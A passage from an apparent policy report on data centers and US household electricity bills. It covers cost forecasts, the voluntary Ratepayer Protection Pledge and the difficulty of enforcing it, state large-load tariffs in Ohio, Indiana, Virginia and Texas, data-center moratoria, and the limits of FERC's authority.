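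The national studies and the PJM figures mostly cover different years and prices, so they do not really contradict each other. For a household in PJM in late 2026, the auction results are the better guide.

### What the forecasts assume

A team led by North Carolina State University (Johnson and colleagues, June 2026) modeled how data centers and cryptocurrency mining could change the cost of electricity. In the model, the national average cost rose by 6% to 29%, depending on the scenario, and costs in some regions rose by as much as 57%. In July 2025, Blackhurst and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that the same two industries could raise the average cost of generating electricity by 8% by 2030. Generation is only part of a household bill, so if it accounts for half, the bill would rise by about 4%. Lawson and colleagues, who report both studies, note that the results depend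 on assumptions about how the market will respond.

*Processing Power* estimates that wholesale electricity prices could rise by 50% by 2028 if developers build the data centers they have proposed and use them heavily. A related analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that data centers could add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation by 2030, or up to 0.23 points if construction of wind and solar farms slows sharply. The Dallas Fed analysis assumes that customers pay higher wholesale costs immediately and that regulators do nothing new to protect them, which Beer and colleagues think is unlikely.

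*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models Texas with 371 announced projects at their reported locations, which together would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. It calculates the cheapest set of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines that could serve them. In the main case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour between May and October, or $16.40 a month for a family that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase, and new transmission causes the rest.

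The researchers then changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Increase in household cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Main case, with the weather of 2023 | 1.64 cents |
| Weather of other years, 2019 to 2022 | 1.28 to 2.26 cents |
| Developers can build gas plants beside data centers | 0.92 cents |
| Lower or higher cost assigned to power cuts | 1.42 to 2.08 cents |
| Data centers do not share in transmission costs | 1.87 cents |

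Location matters too. Adding 5 gigawatts of data centers near Houston without building anything new left 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unserved in a season, compared with 18,700 gigawatt-hours when the same 5 gigawatts were added at Childress, a small town in northwest Texas.

The model assumes that every announced data center will open and run at high utilization, which is pessimistic. It also assumes that planners always build the right plants and lines in time. That is optimistic, because real planners have to deal with permits, equipment shortages and wrong forecasts. It is hard to say which error is larger.

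Some forecasts show savings for households. Beer and colleagues cite an expected saving of $8.50 a month on residential bills in Georgia from 2029 to 2031, and an 8% reduction in residential costs in Michigan from recently approved data center contracts.

### Proving what caused an increase

Anyone checking the framework's promise to households will need an estimate of what they would have paid without new data centers.

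Market monitors are in the best position to estimate the effect on wholesale prices, because they can see what every power plant offered and recalculate the result with less demand. Monitoring Analytics already does this for PJM's capacity auctions. The method assumes that plants' offers would have been the same without data centers. But prices would have been lower for years, so some old plants would have closed and companies would have built fewer new ones. The true effect could be smaller than the monitor's figure, especially over a long period. The price cap could instead make the monitor's figure too low, because the monitor compares the price without data centers to the capped price, and the uncapped price might have been much higher.

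State regulators are better placed to examine what a utility spends. They can require it to show what it built for a data center, then compare the cost with what the data center pays, as E3 did in Virginia and for Amazon. This comparison would miss any change in the wholesale price. In regions without a grid operator, most of the evidence would have to come from utilities' accounts.

A complete estimate would need both, plus a model like the one for Texas to work out what companies would have built otherwise. A national laboratory such as LBNL could probably produce this estimate, but the result would depend on the model's assumptions, and a technology company facing a large bill would have good reason to dispute them in court.

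Congress would also have to decide what to compare household bills with. It could use an estimate of what bills would have been without any data centers, or without just those that opened after a certain date. It would need to decide whether savings on the grid can offset higher capacity prices, and whether a household has been harmed if its bill rose by less than inflation.

Assigning responsibility to a single data center is even harder. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the first quarter of the announced data centers raised wholesale costs by 0.67 cents per kilowatt-hour. The next half added only 0.09 cents, and the final quarter added 0.36. The same data center could therefore be responsible for a large increase or almost none, depending on when it connected. A law that made each company pay for the increase it caused would have to specify whether the last companies to connect pay for the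 final 0.36 cents or all companies share it.

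## What did technology companies promise, and can anyone hold them to it?

Technology companies promised in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge to pay for their data centers' power and grid equipment, but nobody can enforce the pledge. Utilities and state regulators can enforce similar terms in a contract or an order. Those terms usually cover what a utility spends on a data center, but not the higher market prices that have raised bills in the PJM grid region.

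### From separate promises to a joint one

Technology companies had already been making such promises on their own. By January 2026, seven had told three Senate Democrats that they would pay for more of the energy they use. Few regulations would make them keep these promises, according to *Big tech is increasingly promising to pay for spiking power costs* (2026), a news story that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office shared.

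President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), issued the same day, declares that the pledge carries out national policy but assigns no agency to monitor the companies. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, described the approach as relying on the industry's own commitments rather than new legal mandates.

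### What compliance would look like

The pledge starts with a broad promise to protect consumers from price hikes caused by data centers and to lower consumers' costs in the long term. Five specific commitments follow.

The companies agree to "build, bring, or buy" power for their new demand from plants that are "new or otherwise additive", and to pay the full cost. A company that builds a gas plant beside its data center would clearly comply. But the pledge doesn't define "additive", so it's unclear whether the term covers an old plant that would have closed without the company's money. Google's plan to restart the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa probably qualifies, since it would bring a closed plant back into service. Amazon's earlier contract with the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania would be harder to count as additive, because that plant was already supplying the region.

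The pledge also doesn't specify where or when the new power has to be available. A company could open a data center in Virginia and pay for a wind farm in Texas, which would do nothing for Virginia's power supply because most of Texas is on a separate grid. If a new plant opens three years after the data center, the neighbors may pay higher market prices in the meantime. A solar farm can produce as much electricity in a year as a data center uses but supply nothing on a cold winter night, when the grid may be short of power. A strict test would require new power in the same market, available at peak times, by the day the data center opens.

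Some companies have given figures that outsiders could check against such a test. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* reports that Microsoft has contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new supply in the grid region that covers much of the Midwest, more than twice what it uses there. Google has contracted for more than 7.8 gigawatts in Texas. The easiest promise to check appears in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, in which SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell committed xAI to developing 1.2 gigawatts as the main power source for its supercomputer.

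Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, did not sign the pledge, but it had published its own commitments on February 11. These include paying for any price increase its demand causes before new supply arrives, which the pledge doesn't specifically require. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not worked out how to do this for the data centers it leases.

The companies also agree to pay for "all" new power delivery upgrades that their data centers require, but the text weakens this by adding "including adequate network upgrade costs" without defining "adequate". The White House leaves that word out of the summary on its website. A company could show that it had complied by publishing a list of every upgrade built for it, what each one cost and who paid. Most disputes would be about transmission, since large data centers connect to high-voltage lines and rarely affect local distribution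 costs, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy regulators.

Federal rules might prevent a company from paying enough, even if it is willing. A data center may need to pay for both new lines and its share of the existing network to leave its neighbors no worse off. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, warned in Utility Dive that FERC could read its 1994 pricing policy as a ban on charging for both. If FERC reads it that way, he wants the agency to amend the policy.

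The companies promise to negotiate separate rate terms with utilities and states and to pay "whether they use the electricity or not". This addresses the risk that a utility builds for a data center that never needs the power. Two days after the signing, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand their Abilene campus in Texas from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, partly because OpenAI's demand forecasts had changed.

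The pledge commits companies to negotiate but not to reach an agreement, and it doesn't set a minimum payment or contract length. Virginia's regulator requires very large customers to sign contracts of at least 14 years and pay for at least 60% of their contracted generation costs (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026, *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*). A company that paid only that minimum would satisfy the regulator but could fall short of the pledge, which doesn't limit a company's share to 60%. The utility might also have decades of payments left on a power plant when a 14-year contract ends.

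The remaining two commitments are looser. Companies promised to hire locally and set up training programs, but this commitment has no targets. Meta, for example, announced a four-week pilot course for fiber-optic technicians in Ohio. Companies also promised to coordinate with grid operators and offer their backup generators during shortages "whenever possible", which seems to leave the decision to each company.

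None of the five commitments clearly covers the market price of power, so the Regulatory Assistance Project expects the companies to struggle to keep their guarantee. In June 2025, the standard price of power supply for households in the Chicago area rose by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, adding roughly $100 to $200 a year to most customers' bills. The local utility, ComEd, attributed the increase mainly to the first jump in PJM's capacity price, which data centers only partly caused.

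### From seven signatories to more than 300

In March, many of the companies that build data centers had not signed the pledge. For example, Cronkite News (2026) reported that the companies developing Arizona's three largest data centers had not signed.

On July 23, Trump announced that more than 200 other utilities, developers, cooperatives and states had joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge (White House, *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*, 2026). The signers included 23 governors and at least 187 companies, among them 55 utilities and 27 data center developers (Boak and Daly, *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*, 2026). By late November, the White House counted more than 300 organizations.

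That total overstates how widely the pledge has spread, because it counts American Electric Power and seven of its subsidiaries separately and includes several trade associations. The White House claims the pledge covers 80% of the power delivered to homes and businesses and protects 263 million people. These figures presumably include everyone whose utility has signed, whether or not anybody plans a data center nearby.

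The new signers' obligations are less clear. The five commitments are written for companies that need power for data centers, but the new signers include utilities, which sell that power. In the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), Indiana Michigan Power said its signature reaffirmed a principle it already followed.

The 23 governors, all Republicans, promised to carry out the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them, according to *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026).

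The Wall Street Journal and other skeptics had doubted that anyone could enforce the pledge, because state regulators, buyers and sellers determine power prices. The White House presents the expansion as an answer to them and claims it now has commitments from all three groups. EPA (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency's announcement of the expansion, similarly describes the pledge as covering everyone whose decisions determine what a family pays. But the list includes no state utility commissions, which approve household rates.

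### Who could enforce it?

The pledge has no penalties, and companies don't have to report anything. Power Magazine noted in March that the White House had announced no independent audits and no method for deciding whether a company had paid enough. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the companies were making themselves accountable to the president and the American people. In practice, a company that breaks the pledge risks bad publicity and Trump's displeasure.

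Some supporters prefer a voluntary pledge. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, praised it for letting companies decide whether to invest in generation, pay for grid upgrades or negotiate rates. The pledge commits companies to all three, so even its supporters disagree about what it requires.

On March 25, Senators Scott of Florida and Marshall introduced *S. Con. Res. 30* (2026), which would declare the pledge "sound national policy" and encourage other companies to make equivalent commitments. The Senate sent the resolution to committee. Even if both chambers passed it, it would impose no duty on any company. The Ratepayer Protection Act is a separate bill.

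Critics mostly agree that states would have to enforce the pledge. Anya Draves, writing for the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center, quotes Peskoe's view that the pledge "does nothing to help consumers" because states control how utilities set rates. Draves adds that a state with strict rules could lose data centers, and the jobs and tax revenue that come with them, to a more lenient state. The pledge could help a little with this problem. If every large company has promised to pay its full costs everywhere, a state that demands full payment adds no new obligation, and its regulator can quote the pledge to any signatory that objects.

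Klaus and MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution, are more hopeful. They argue that separate rates and payment for unused power are the right solutions to the two main problems, which are shared costs and abandoned investments. But regulators, legislatures and governors would have to turn these promises into detailed rules, and by July 2026 only some states had adopted any of them. Klaus and MacCarthy suggest that the national association of state regulators or an independent body write a model set of rates that states could copy. The article discloses that Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but its main conclusion, that the pledge needs enforcement, doesn't particularly favor those donors.

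A utility can demand payment under a contract it has signed with a data center, and a state can impose terms by order that a company would not have offered. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026) concludes that large-load tariffs, the special rates and contract terms that many states now use, are the strongest tool available against the cost of failed projects. Google already uses contracts with guaranteed minimum payments and collateral, and Indiana regulators have approved an agreement with Amazon that should save other customers about $1 billion over 15 years.

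The reply to the critics is good on a utility's own spending but weaker on wholesale prices. Abe Silverman, a research scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told Latitude Media that no state can fully protect itself from the higher market costs that data centers cause, so PJM and FERC will have to act too.

### Have the companies kept their word?

Since companies don't have to report on their progress, the evidence is patchy. In July, the White House credited the pledge with "already delivering real relief" and listed deals in seven states. But Latitude Media found that the deals with announced long-term savings all predated the pledge. Companies can keep their promises through contracts they had already signed, but those contracts aren't evidence that the pledge changed anything.

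The savings can also be smaller than they sound. In Michigan, the utility DTE promised not to seek another rate increase until at least 2028 if Google and Oracle both get their data centers running, but it had already requested a $500 million increase in 2026. Georgia Power froze its rates in July 2025 after raising them six times since 2022. Utilities nationwide had asked for $18.6 billion in increases by late July 2026, although much of that was unrelated to data centers.

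One of the White House's examples closely matches the promise of new power. The White House says Crusoe, a developer that has signed the pledge, is supplying its new 900-megawatt campus in Abilene entirely with its own gas generation and batteries.

The White House says that Meta is paying all the costs of connecting its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. But the utility, Entergy, wants to buy an aging gas plant in Texas. A consultant to Louisiana's regulator said the plant would mainly serve Meta and raise other customers' rates, while Entergy and Meta say it would meet general growth in demand. If the consultant is right and other customers end up paying, the purchase would be hard to reconcile with Meta's promise to pay the full cost of new power.

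The evidence from Illinois is less favorable to Microsoft. ComEd, worried about huge requests for power, proposed that new data centers pay a security deposit. According to Jacobs (2026), in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, Microsoft argued that it should not have to sign binding commitments to pay for the costs it causes. Jacobs is an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has argued for stronger protections in the same case. Microsoft could reply that it promised to negotiate its rates voluntarily, not to accept whatever a utility proposes. That would fit the wording of the pledge, but it is not a good sign for anyone relying on the pledge.

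Jacobs calls the deposit a half-measure because it ensures that a data center pays its bill but doesn't change how much of the cost that bill includes. ComEd's parent company, Exelon, has also signed the pledge, yet Jacobs found that under its filings with federal regulators, all customers still share the transmission costs of new data centers.

Companies have also resisted laws that would make their promises compulsory. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that some signatories were opposing state legislation to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. The pledge doesn't prohibit lobbying, and a company might have reasonable objections to a particular bill. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, complained of "minimal tangible progress" in a statement that CleanTechnica published as *Utilities &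 Big Tech Pay Lip Service, “Pledge” to Keep Costs Down* (2026). However, it criticized Duke Energy specifically over coal and gas plants, and the pledge doesn't restrict the type of fuel.

The companies' guarantee that data centers would not increase household costs failed most clearly in PJM, where data centers were still raising costs in the July auction. In October, *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (Jacobs, 2026) put the cost of meeting new demand there at up to $9 billion a year. Some of this was probably unavoidable, since no company could have built a large power plant between March and July. The auction results also don't show which companies are responsible, because they combine signatories' demand with everyone else's.

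## How do states make data centers pay their own way?

States mainly use large-load tariffs, which are separate prices and contract terms for very large electricity customers. A strict tariff makes a data center pay for most of what the utility builds to serve it, even if the data center never uses the power. But a tariff can't stop data centers from raising prices across a regional market. Some states and counties have paused new projects while they decide what else to do.

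### Why the job falls to the states

States handle most regulation of electric utilities and power plants, as Lawson and colleagues explain. A legislature can pass a law on data centers, but a state utility regulator can often create a new class of customer under its existing authority.

A large-load tariff usually starts as a proposal from the utility. Consumer advocates, manufacturers and technology companies argue about the terms, and the regulator approves, changes or rejects them. Once approved, the terms bind every new customer above a certain size, including companies that never signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

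Regulators have good reason to worry that predicted demand won't arrive. The Regulatory Assistance Project notes that this happened in much of the country in the 1980s, when utilities that owned their own power plants expected a lot of growth that never came.

### The parts of a large-load tariff

Suppose a data center contracts for 600 megawatts under a tariff that charges $15 a month for each kilowatt of demand, with a minimum bill of 85% of the contracted amount. The data center pays for at least 510 megawatts, or $7.65 million a month. If it draws only 200 megawatts, an ordinary tariff with the same charge but no minimum bill would bring in $3 million, and the utility would probably try to recover the other $4.65 million from its other customers.

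The minimum bill doesn't remove all of the risk. At full demand the data center would pay $9 million a month, so its neighbors could still have to cover $1.35 million. This charge also gives the data center no reason to use less power, because it pays the same $7.65 million whether it draws 400 megawatts or 200. A regulator could offer a lower minimum to data centers that agree to cut their demand at peak times.

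A minimum bill also protects households only if the charge per kilowatt is high enough. The minimum bill here is about $92 million a year, but in the earlier example, a utility spent $300 million a year on upgrades for a data center of this size. To collect that much from the minimum bill alone, the utility would have to charge about $49 per kilowatt a month.

Contract length matters because the equipment outlasts the contract. If a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations with a 40-year life and writes off the cost evenly, it still has $700 million on its books after 12 years. The data center's payments until then go largely toward the utility's return, taxes and running costs. If the data center leaves when its contract ends and nobody else needs the equipment, the remaining customers may have to pay the $700 million.

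A customer that leaves early pays an exit fee. If the customer in this example left after six years of a 12-year contract, the utility would still have $850 million in unrecovered costs. A fee equal to three years of minimum bills would bring in $275 million, and one equal to all six remaining years would bring in $551 million. Neither would cover the full amount, although the utility might find another customer for some of the capacity.

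The utility can collect that fee only from a company that can pay it, so tariffs also require collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit. Collateral matters most when the customer is a small developer or a subsidiary that a technology company set up for one project. At $50,000 per megawatt, the collateral for this data center would be $30 million, less than four months of minimum bills.

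Many regulators also require data centers to make a payment for upgrades before construction starts. The utility doesn't earn a return on equipment the data center has paid for, so that cost stays out of other customers' rates. The payment typically covers the line and substation that connect the data center to the grid, but is less likely to cover work on the wider network.

All of these terms apply only above a size threshold. A low threshold covers more data centers but also burdens smaller businesses, while a high one encourages developers to split a campus into pieces that fall below it. Texas sets its threshold at 75 megawatts. In April 2026, it had 157 planned data centers and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 megawatts, according to *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), a set of slides by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. Together they would need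 almost 8,800 megawatts, as much as 14 or 15 data centers the size of the hypothetical one.

### How four states set their terms

Ohio, Indiana, Virginia and Texas have each made different choices.

| State | Who must comply | Minimum payment | Length of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (AEP Ohio) | New data centers above 25 megawatts | 85% of contracted demand | 12 years, including up to 4 years of growth |
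| Indiana (Indiana Michigan Power) | Customers of 70 megawatts at one site, or 150 megawatts in total | 80% of contracted demand | 12 years, after up to 5 years of growth |
| Virginia (Dominion) | Customers of 25 megawatts or more that run fairly steadily | 85% for transmission and distribution, 60% for generation | 14 years |
| Texas (2025 law) | Customers of 75 megawatts or more | No minimum bill in the law; developers post security instead | No fixed contract length in the law |

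The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved AEP Ohio's tariff in July 2025. Data centers there also have to show that they are financially sound and pay an exit fee if they cancel. Technology companies objected that the tariff singled them out, since a steel mill of the same size would not face these terms. They had a point, because any large customer can leave a utility with unused lines. The commission argued that no other industry was asking for nearly as much power.

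Ohio's 12 years include the period when a data center is still adding servers, while Indiana's 12 years begin after that period. A data center that takes four years to reach full demand would therefore spend eight years at that level in Ohio, compared with 12 in Indiana.

AEP Ohio doesn't own power plants, so its minimum bill protects customers mainly against the cost of unused wires. Dominion owns both plants and wires, so Virginia's regulator set a separate minimum for each, under rates that begin in January 2027. If $5 of the hypothetical $15 charge paid for wires and $10 for power plants, Dominion's terms would set a minimum of $6.15 million a month, compared with $7.65 million if 85% applied to everything. The lower minimum leaves other customers more exposed, although Dominion could find another use for spare generating capacity more easily than for a line that runs to one campus.

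Texas took another approach because many of its customers choose their own power supplier, and a wires company there can't write a contract that covers power plants. The state's 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, is meant to ensure that developers are serious before anyone builds for them. They must pay at least $100,000 for a first study, prove that they control the site and make a financial commitment, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. An early version of the bill on the Texas Legislature's website required the utility to hold the promised capacity for a customer that had paid. The law also lets the grid operator disconnect data centers before other customers during shortages.

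The study fee is trivial for a project that costs billions of dollars, so the financial commitment matters a lot. In March 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed requiring security of $50,000 per megawatt and a non-refundable fee of the same amount. A 600-megawatt data center would have posted $30 million in security and paid another $30 million in fees.

Under the draft, if a developer withdrew or missed its deadlines by more than six months, the utility would have deducted its own costs from the security and returned only 20% of the remainder, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. If the utility had spent $10 million on the hypothetical data center, the developer would have gotten back $4 million of its $30 million. A successful developer would have received a full refund only after its data center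 had run at its contracted peak for five years.

The commission softened these rules before adopting them on September 18. It dropped the non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to reach their milestones (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Longer deadlines are reasonable when transformers and other equipment arrive late through no fault of the developer. Dropping the fee is a bigger loss. Developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts in Texas by August, and at $50,000 per megawatt the fee would have come to almost $24 billion. Most developers would surely have withdrawn some requests rather than pay for them all.

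### Did developers withdraw their requests?

Data centers had requested more than 30 gigawatts from AEP Ohio before its tariff took effect, and about 13 gigawatts remained afterward. The drop suggests that developers had been requesting power they did not firmly expect to use, perhaps while making the same request in several states. Some may have had real projects and moved them to a state with easier terms. The total doesn't show how many did each, but either way AEP Ohio has fewer lines to plan for customers who may never arrive.

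Requests to connect to the Texas grid kept growing after the legislature passed its law in June 2025. They reached 438 gigawatts in June 2026, nearly 90% of it from data centers, according to Utility Dive, and grew by another 36 gigawatts by early August. This growth doesn't show whether the law works, because the commission had not yet adopted the connection rules. The 15-month delay left the grid operator to deal with requests equal to more than five times the state's record peak demand.

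Many of those requests were at an early stage or poorly prepared. Developers must give ERCOT a technical model of how their data center will behave on the grid. ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models by August, and only about 18% were acceptable the first time.

No state has enough experience yet to show whether a tariff keeps household bills down over the life of a power line. Ohio's tariff is less than two years old, and Dominion's new rates haven't started.

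### Laws in other states

By July 2026, at least eight states had passed laws to keep other customers from paying data centers' costs: Florida, Minnesota, New Jersey, Oklahoma, Oregon, South Dakota, Tennessee and Texas. *States are stepping up to protect households from rising energy bills* (Ramanan and Donalds, 2026), written for the Clean Energy Group, an advocacy organization, describes each law. Republican governors signed five of the laws and Democratic governors three, so this is one of the few parts of AI policy on which the parties mostly agree.

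All eight laws require large customers to pay for the grid upgrades they need, and all but those in Tennessee and Texas also call for a separate customer class or tariff. But a legislature can set these requirements and leave the difficult numbers to others. Oklahoma's law, for example, requires electricity suppliers to create separate terms for large customers, but a minimum bill of either 50% or 90% might satisfy it.

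Some states also tax data centers or charge them fees. Minnesota ended a sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity and created a fee that pays for clean energy programs for low-income households. Virginia recently passed a tax on the electricity that data centers use. Such taxes lower families' electricity bills only if lawmakers use the money for that purpose.

New Jersey's law, which Governor Mikie Sherrill signed in July, has the most unusual provision, which lets a data center secure grid capacity by paying for efficiency upgrades in people's homes. If better insulation and air conditioners cut each home's peak demand by 1 kilowatt, a 600-megawatt data center would need to upgrade 600,000 homes to offset its demand. A smaller program could still provide some capacity sooner than a new power plant.

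In July, Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, asked developers to commit voluntarily to protecting consumers from higher energy bills. These commitments have the same weakness as the White House pledge unless the state's regulator puts them into contracts.

### What a tariff misses

The biggest gap is the regional price of capacity. A new data center can push that price up even if it pays its minimum bill for wires in full.

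Ohio's tariff can't close this gap, because it doesn't apply to data centers in other PJM states. New Jersey's efficiency provision is more useful here than most tariffs because it reduces demand in the same market. States can also influence how suddenly a price increase reaches households. The Regulatory Assistance Project explains that where households buy a standard supply of power through the utility, state policy on how the utility buys that power determines when a higher capacity price appears in rates. Spreading those purchases over several years makes the increase more gradual but doesn't prevent it.

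Shared transmission lines are another problem. In July 2026, Virginia's regulator was considering how much of Dominion's transmission costs data centers should pay. But it can't stop the utility from passing on the cost of a line that the grid operator has already billed to it under federal rules. Under those rules, which federal regulators are reviewing, Maryland customers may have to pay for a line that serves a data center in Virginia.

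Confidential contracts make both problems harder to check. Some data centers buy power under a special contract with the utility instead of the published tariff. The regulator and the state's consumer advocate can usually read the contract, but the public version may leave out the price, the minimum payment or even the customer's name. A company may have a good commercial reason to keep its power price from competitors, but this secrecy prevents anyone outside the case from checking whether other customers are paying some of the cost. Florida and Texas now require more disclosure of how much electricity data centers expect to use, which should improve forecasts but doesn't reveal what the data centers pay.

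A regulator could avoid much of this by publishing the total cost of serving all of a utility's data centers and the total they pay. If the totals covered several companies, they would reveal little about any one of them. In an area with only one data center, the regulator would have to choose between the company's privacy and the public's ability to check the deal.

### Why many communities would rather say no

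Even a perfect tariff would address only higher utility bills, which are one of several concerns people have about data centers near them. Ramanan and Donalds report that a Gallup poll found 70% of Americans oppose data center construction in their area. Besides higher bills, people mentioned water and energy use, pollution and the loss of land.

The poll asked about people's own area, so it doesn't show that 70% want the country to stop building data centers. Many people who use AI every day might still prefer that data centers be built in another county. The politics are difficult because some community has to accept each data center, while most of the benefits of the AI it runs go to people elsewhere. Developers are also moving into rural areas where they can get power sooner, so people are now arguing about data centers in places that have never had one.

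### New York's pause

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for the largest ones for up to a year. The pause applies to data centers above 40 megawatts, according to Ramanan and Donalds. It gives officials time to write rules that protect electricity customers, water supplies and nearby communities.

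Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that the state legislature had already passed a bill with its own one-year moratorium, but Hochul acted by executive order instead. A governor can end an executive order at any time, but she could not have ended a law on her own. This may be one reason Democratic lawmakers and environmental groups were still pushing for legislation two weeks later, as French (2026) reported in *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*.

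Supporters of a pause argue that a data center lasts for decades, so a state should settle the rules before it approves one. In 2022, New York imposed a similar pause, blocking permits for new cryptocurrency mines for two years while it studied their effect on the environment.

The main objection to New York's moratorium is the lost investment. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the value of the affected projects at $10 billion. That is probably an upper limit on what New York will lose, because some developers will wait a year and others might never have built. But developers who can build in other states have an obvious reason to do so, and New York would then lose their tax payments, construction jobs and perhaps their contributions to the cost of the grid.

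The pause was still in force in early October, when Hochul promoted it at a Hudson Valley farm, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026). It can last until July 2027.

### The pause in Texas

Texas is a more surprising place for a pause, because it had welcomed data centers and its governor, Greg Abbott, is a Republican. In June 2026, Abbott ordered that data centers fully fund the electric infrastructure they need, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). On August 3, he told regulators and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking to connect to the grid, and no project could move forward until they finished. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) says the state will deny a connection to any project that fails to comply.

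ERCOT responded the same day by halting connection approvals for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more and suspending a study of how to connect the first large group of them. The group included about 300 data centers of that size, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). Factories can still connect, as can smaller data centers.

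The audit has two parts. In the first, ERCOT is checking whether each project is real, for example by looking for a deed or lease, orders for equipment with long delivery times, and signed contracts with builders. It also planned to inspect some sites. Developers can explain or correct problems, but ERCOT will remove projects that fail the check or don't reply. The second part covers the effect on communities, including water, public incentives and who owns the project, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

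The case for the first part is strong. If most of the 474 gigawatts will never exist, a study that includes all of it would overestimate how many power lines Texas needs, and households would help pay for the extra ones. An audit that removes the speculative projects would also help the serious ones waiting behind them.

The pause hurts developers who did everything the state asked. When it began, 17 large projects, mostly data centers, had passed every step except the final approval to switch on. Together they would eventually need 6.6 gigawatts. Any lines already built for them now bring in less money than planned. The pause has also delayed ERCOT's long-term forecast and its assessment of whether the state will have enough power, because both depend on knowing which projects will go ahead.

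Others thought Abbott's order was too weak. Webb (2026) reported in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that Gina Hinojosa, his Democratic opponent in the November election, wanted a moratorium until the legislature meets. Abbott lost. Later that month, the state's environmental regulator resumed work on data center permits, which Abbott had also told it to stop approving, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026).

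That decision doesn't lift the pause on grid connections. ERCOT planned to file both audit reports on December 10, and the utility commission is due to meet on December 17. Even if the commission lets projects proceed that day, ERCOT has said it won't finish the suspended study by the original deadline of April 9, 2027. The legislature returns in January and could change the rules again. Developers in Texas need both an environmental permit and a grid connection, and by early December they could make progress only on the permit, although DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* describes the halt as one on permits.

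### Local bans

Cities and counties can stop a data center through zoning. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban on new data center applications after residents objected to a large project. In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, DCD reported. Loudoun has more data centers than any other county in the country and collects a lot of tax from them, so its vote is stronger evidence of public frustration than a ban in a town that has never had a data center.

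The White House's framework would leave zoning decisions like these alone. The pauses in New York and Texas would probably survive too, even though they aren't zoning decisions, because they apply to data centers whether or not the centers run AI. Florida has gone further in protecting local control, with a 2026 law that preserves local governments' power to approve or reject a data center.

The effect of a pause on data-center projects on local electricity bills depends on the size of the surrounding power market. New York and most of Texas each have their own grid operator, so a project that moves from either state to Ohio takes its demand out of the market where local households buy power. Loudoun County, Virginia, is in the same market as Ohio, PJM. If a developer moves a project from Loudoun to Ohio, the county avoids the noise, the buildings and the new power lines, but its households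 still buy capacity in the same auction as the data center.

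## What can federal energy regulators do?

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can change the rules of a power market that crosses state lines, which no state can do alone. It oversees how grid operators study requests for transmission service, which services they offer and how they divide the cost of shared lines among utilities. It can't set the retail price that a household or data center pays its utility. Between October 2025 and November 2026, FERC mostly pushed grid operators to rewrite their own rules, and few of the new rules had taken effect by early December.

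### Where federal authority stops

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. Connecting a large data center involves both, because FERC regulates the high-voltage line it connects to, while a state usually regulates the utility that sells it electricity.

FERC already controls how power plants connect to the interstate grid. Supporters of extending that control to data centers argue that a 600-megawatt data center strains the same lines as a 600-megawatt power plant, so one regulator should handle both. Opponents reply that a customer's connection is part of its retail service. Both sides can cite *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), in which the Supreme Court held that FERC may regulate practices that directly affect wholesale prices, even if those practices also affect retail markets, but may not regulate retail sales.

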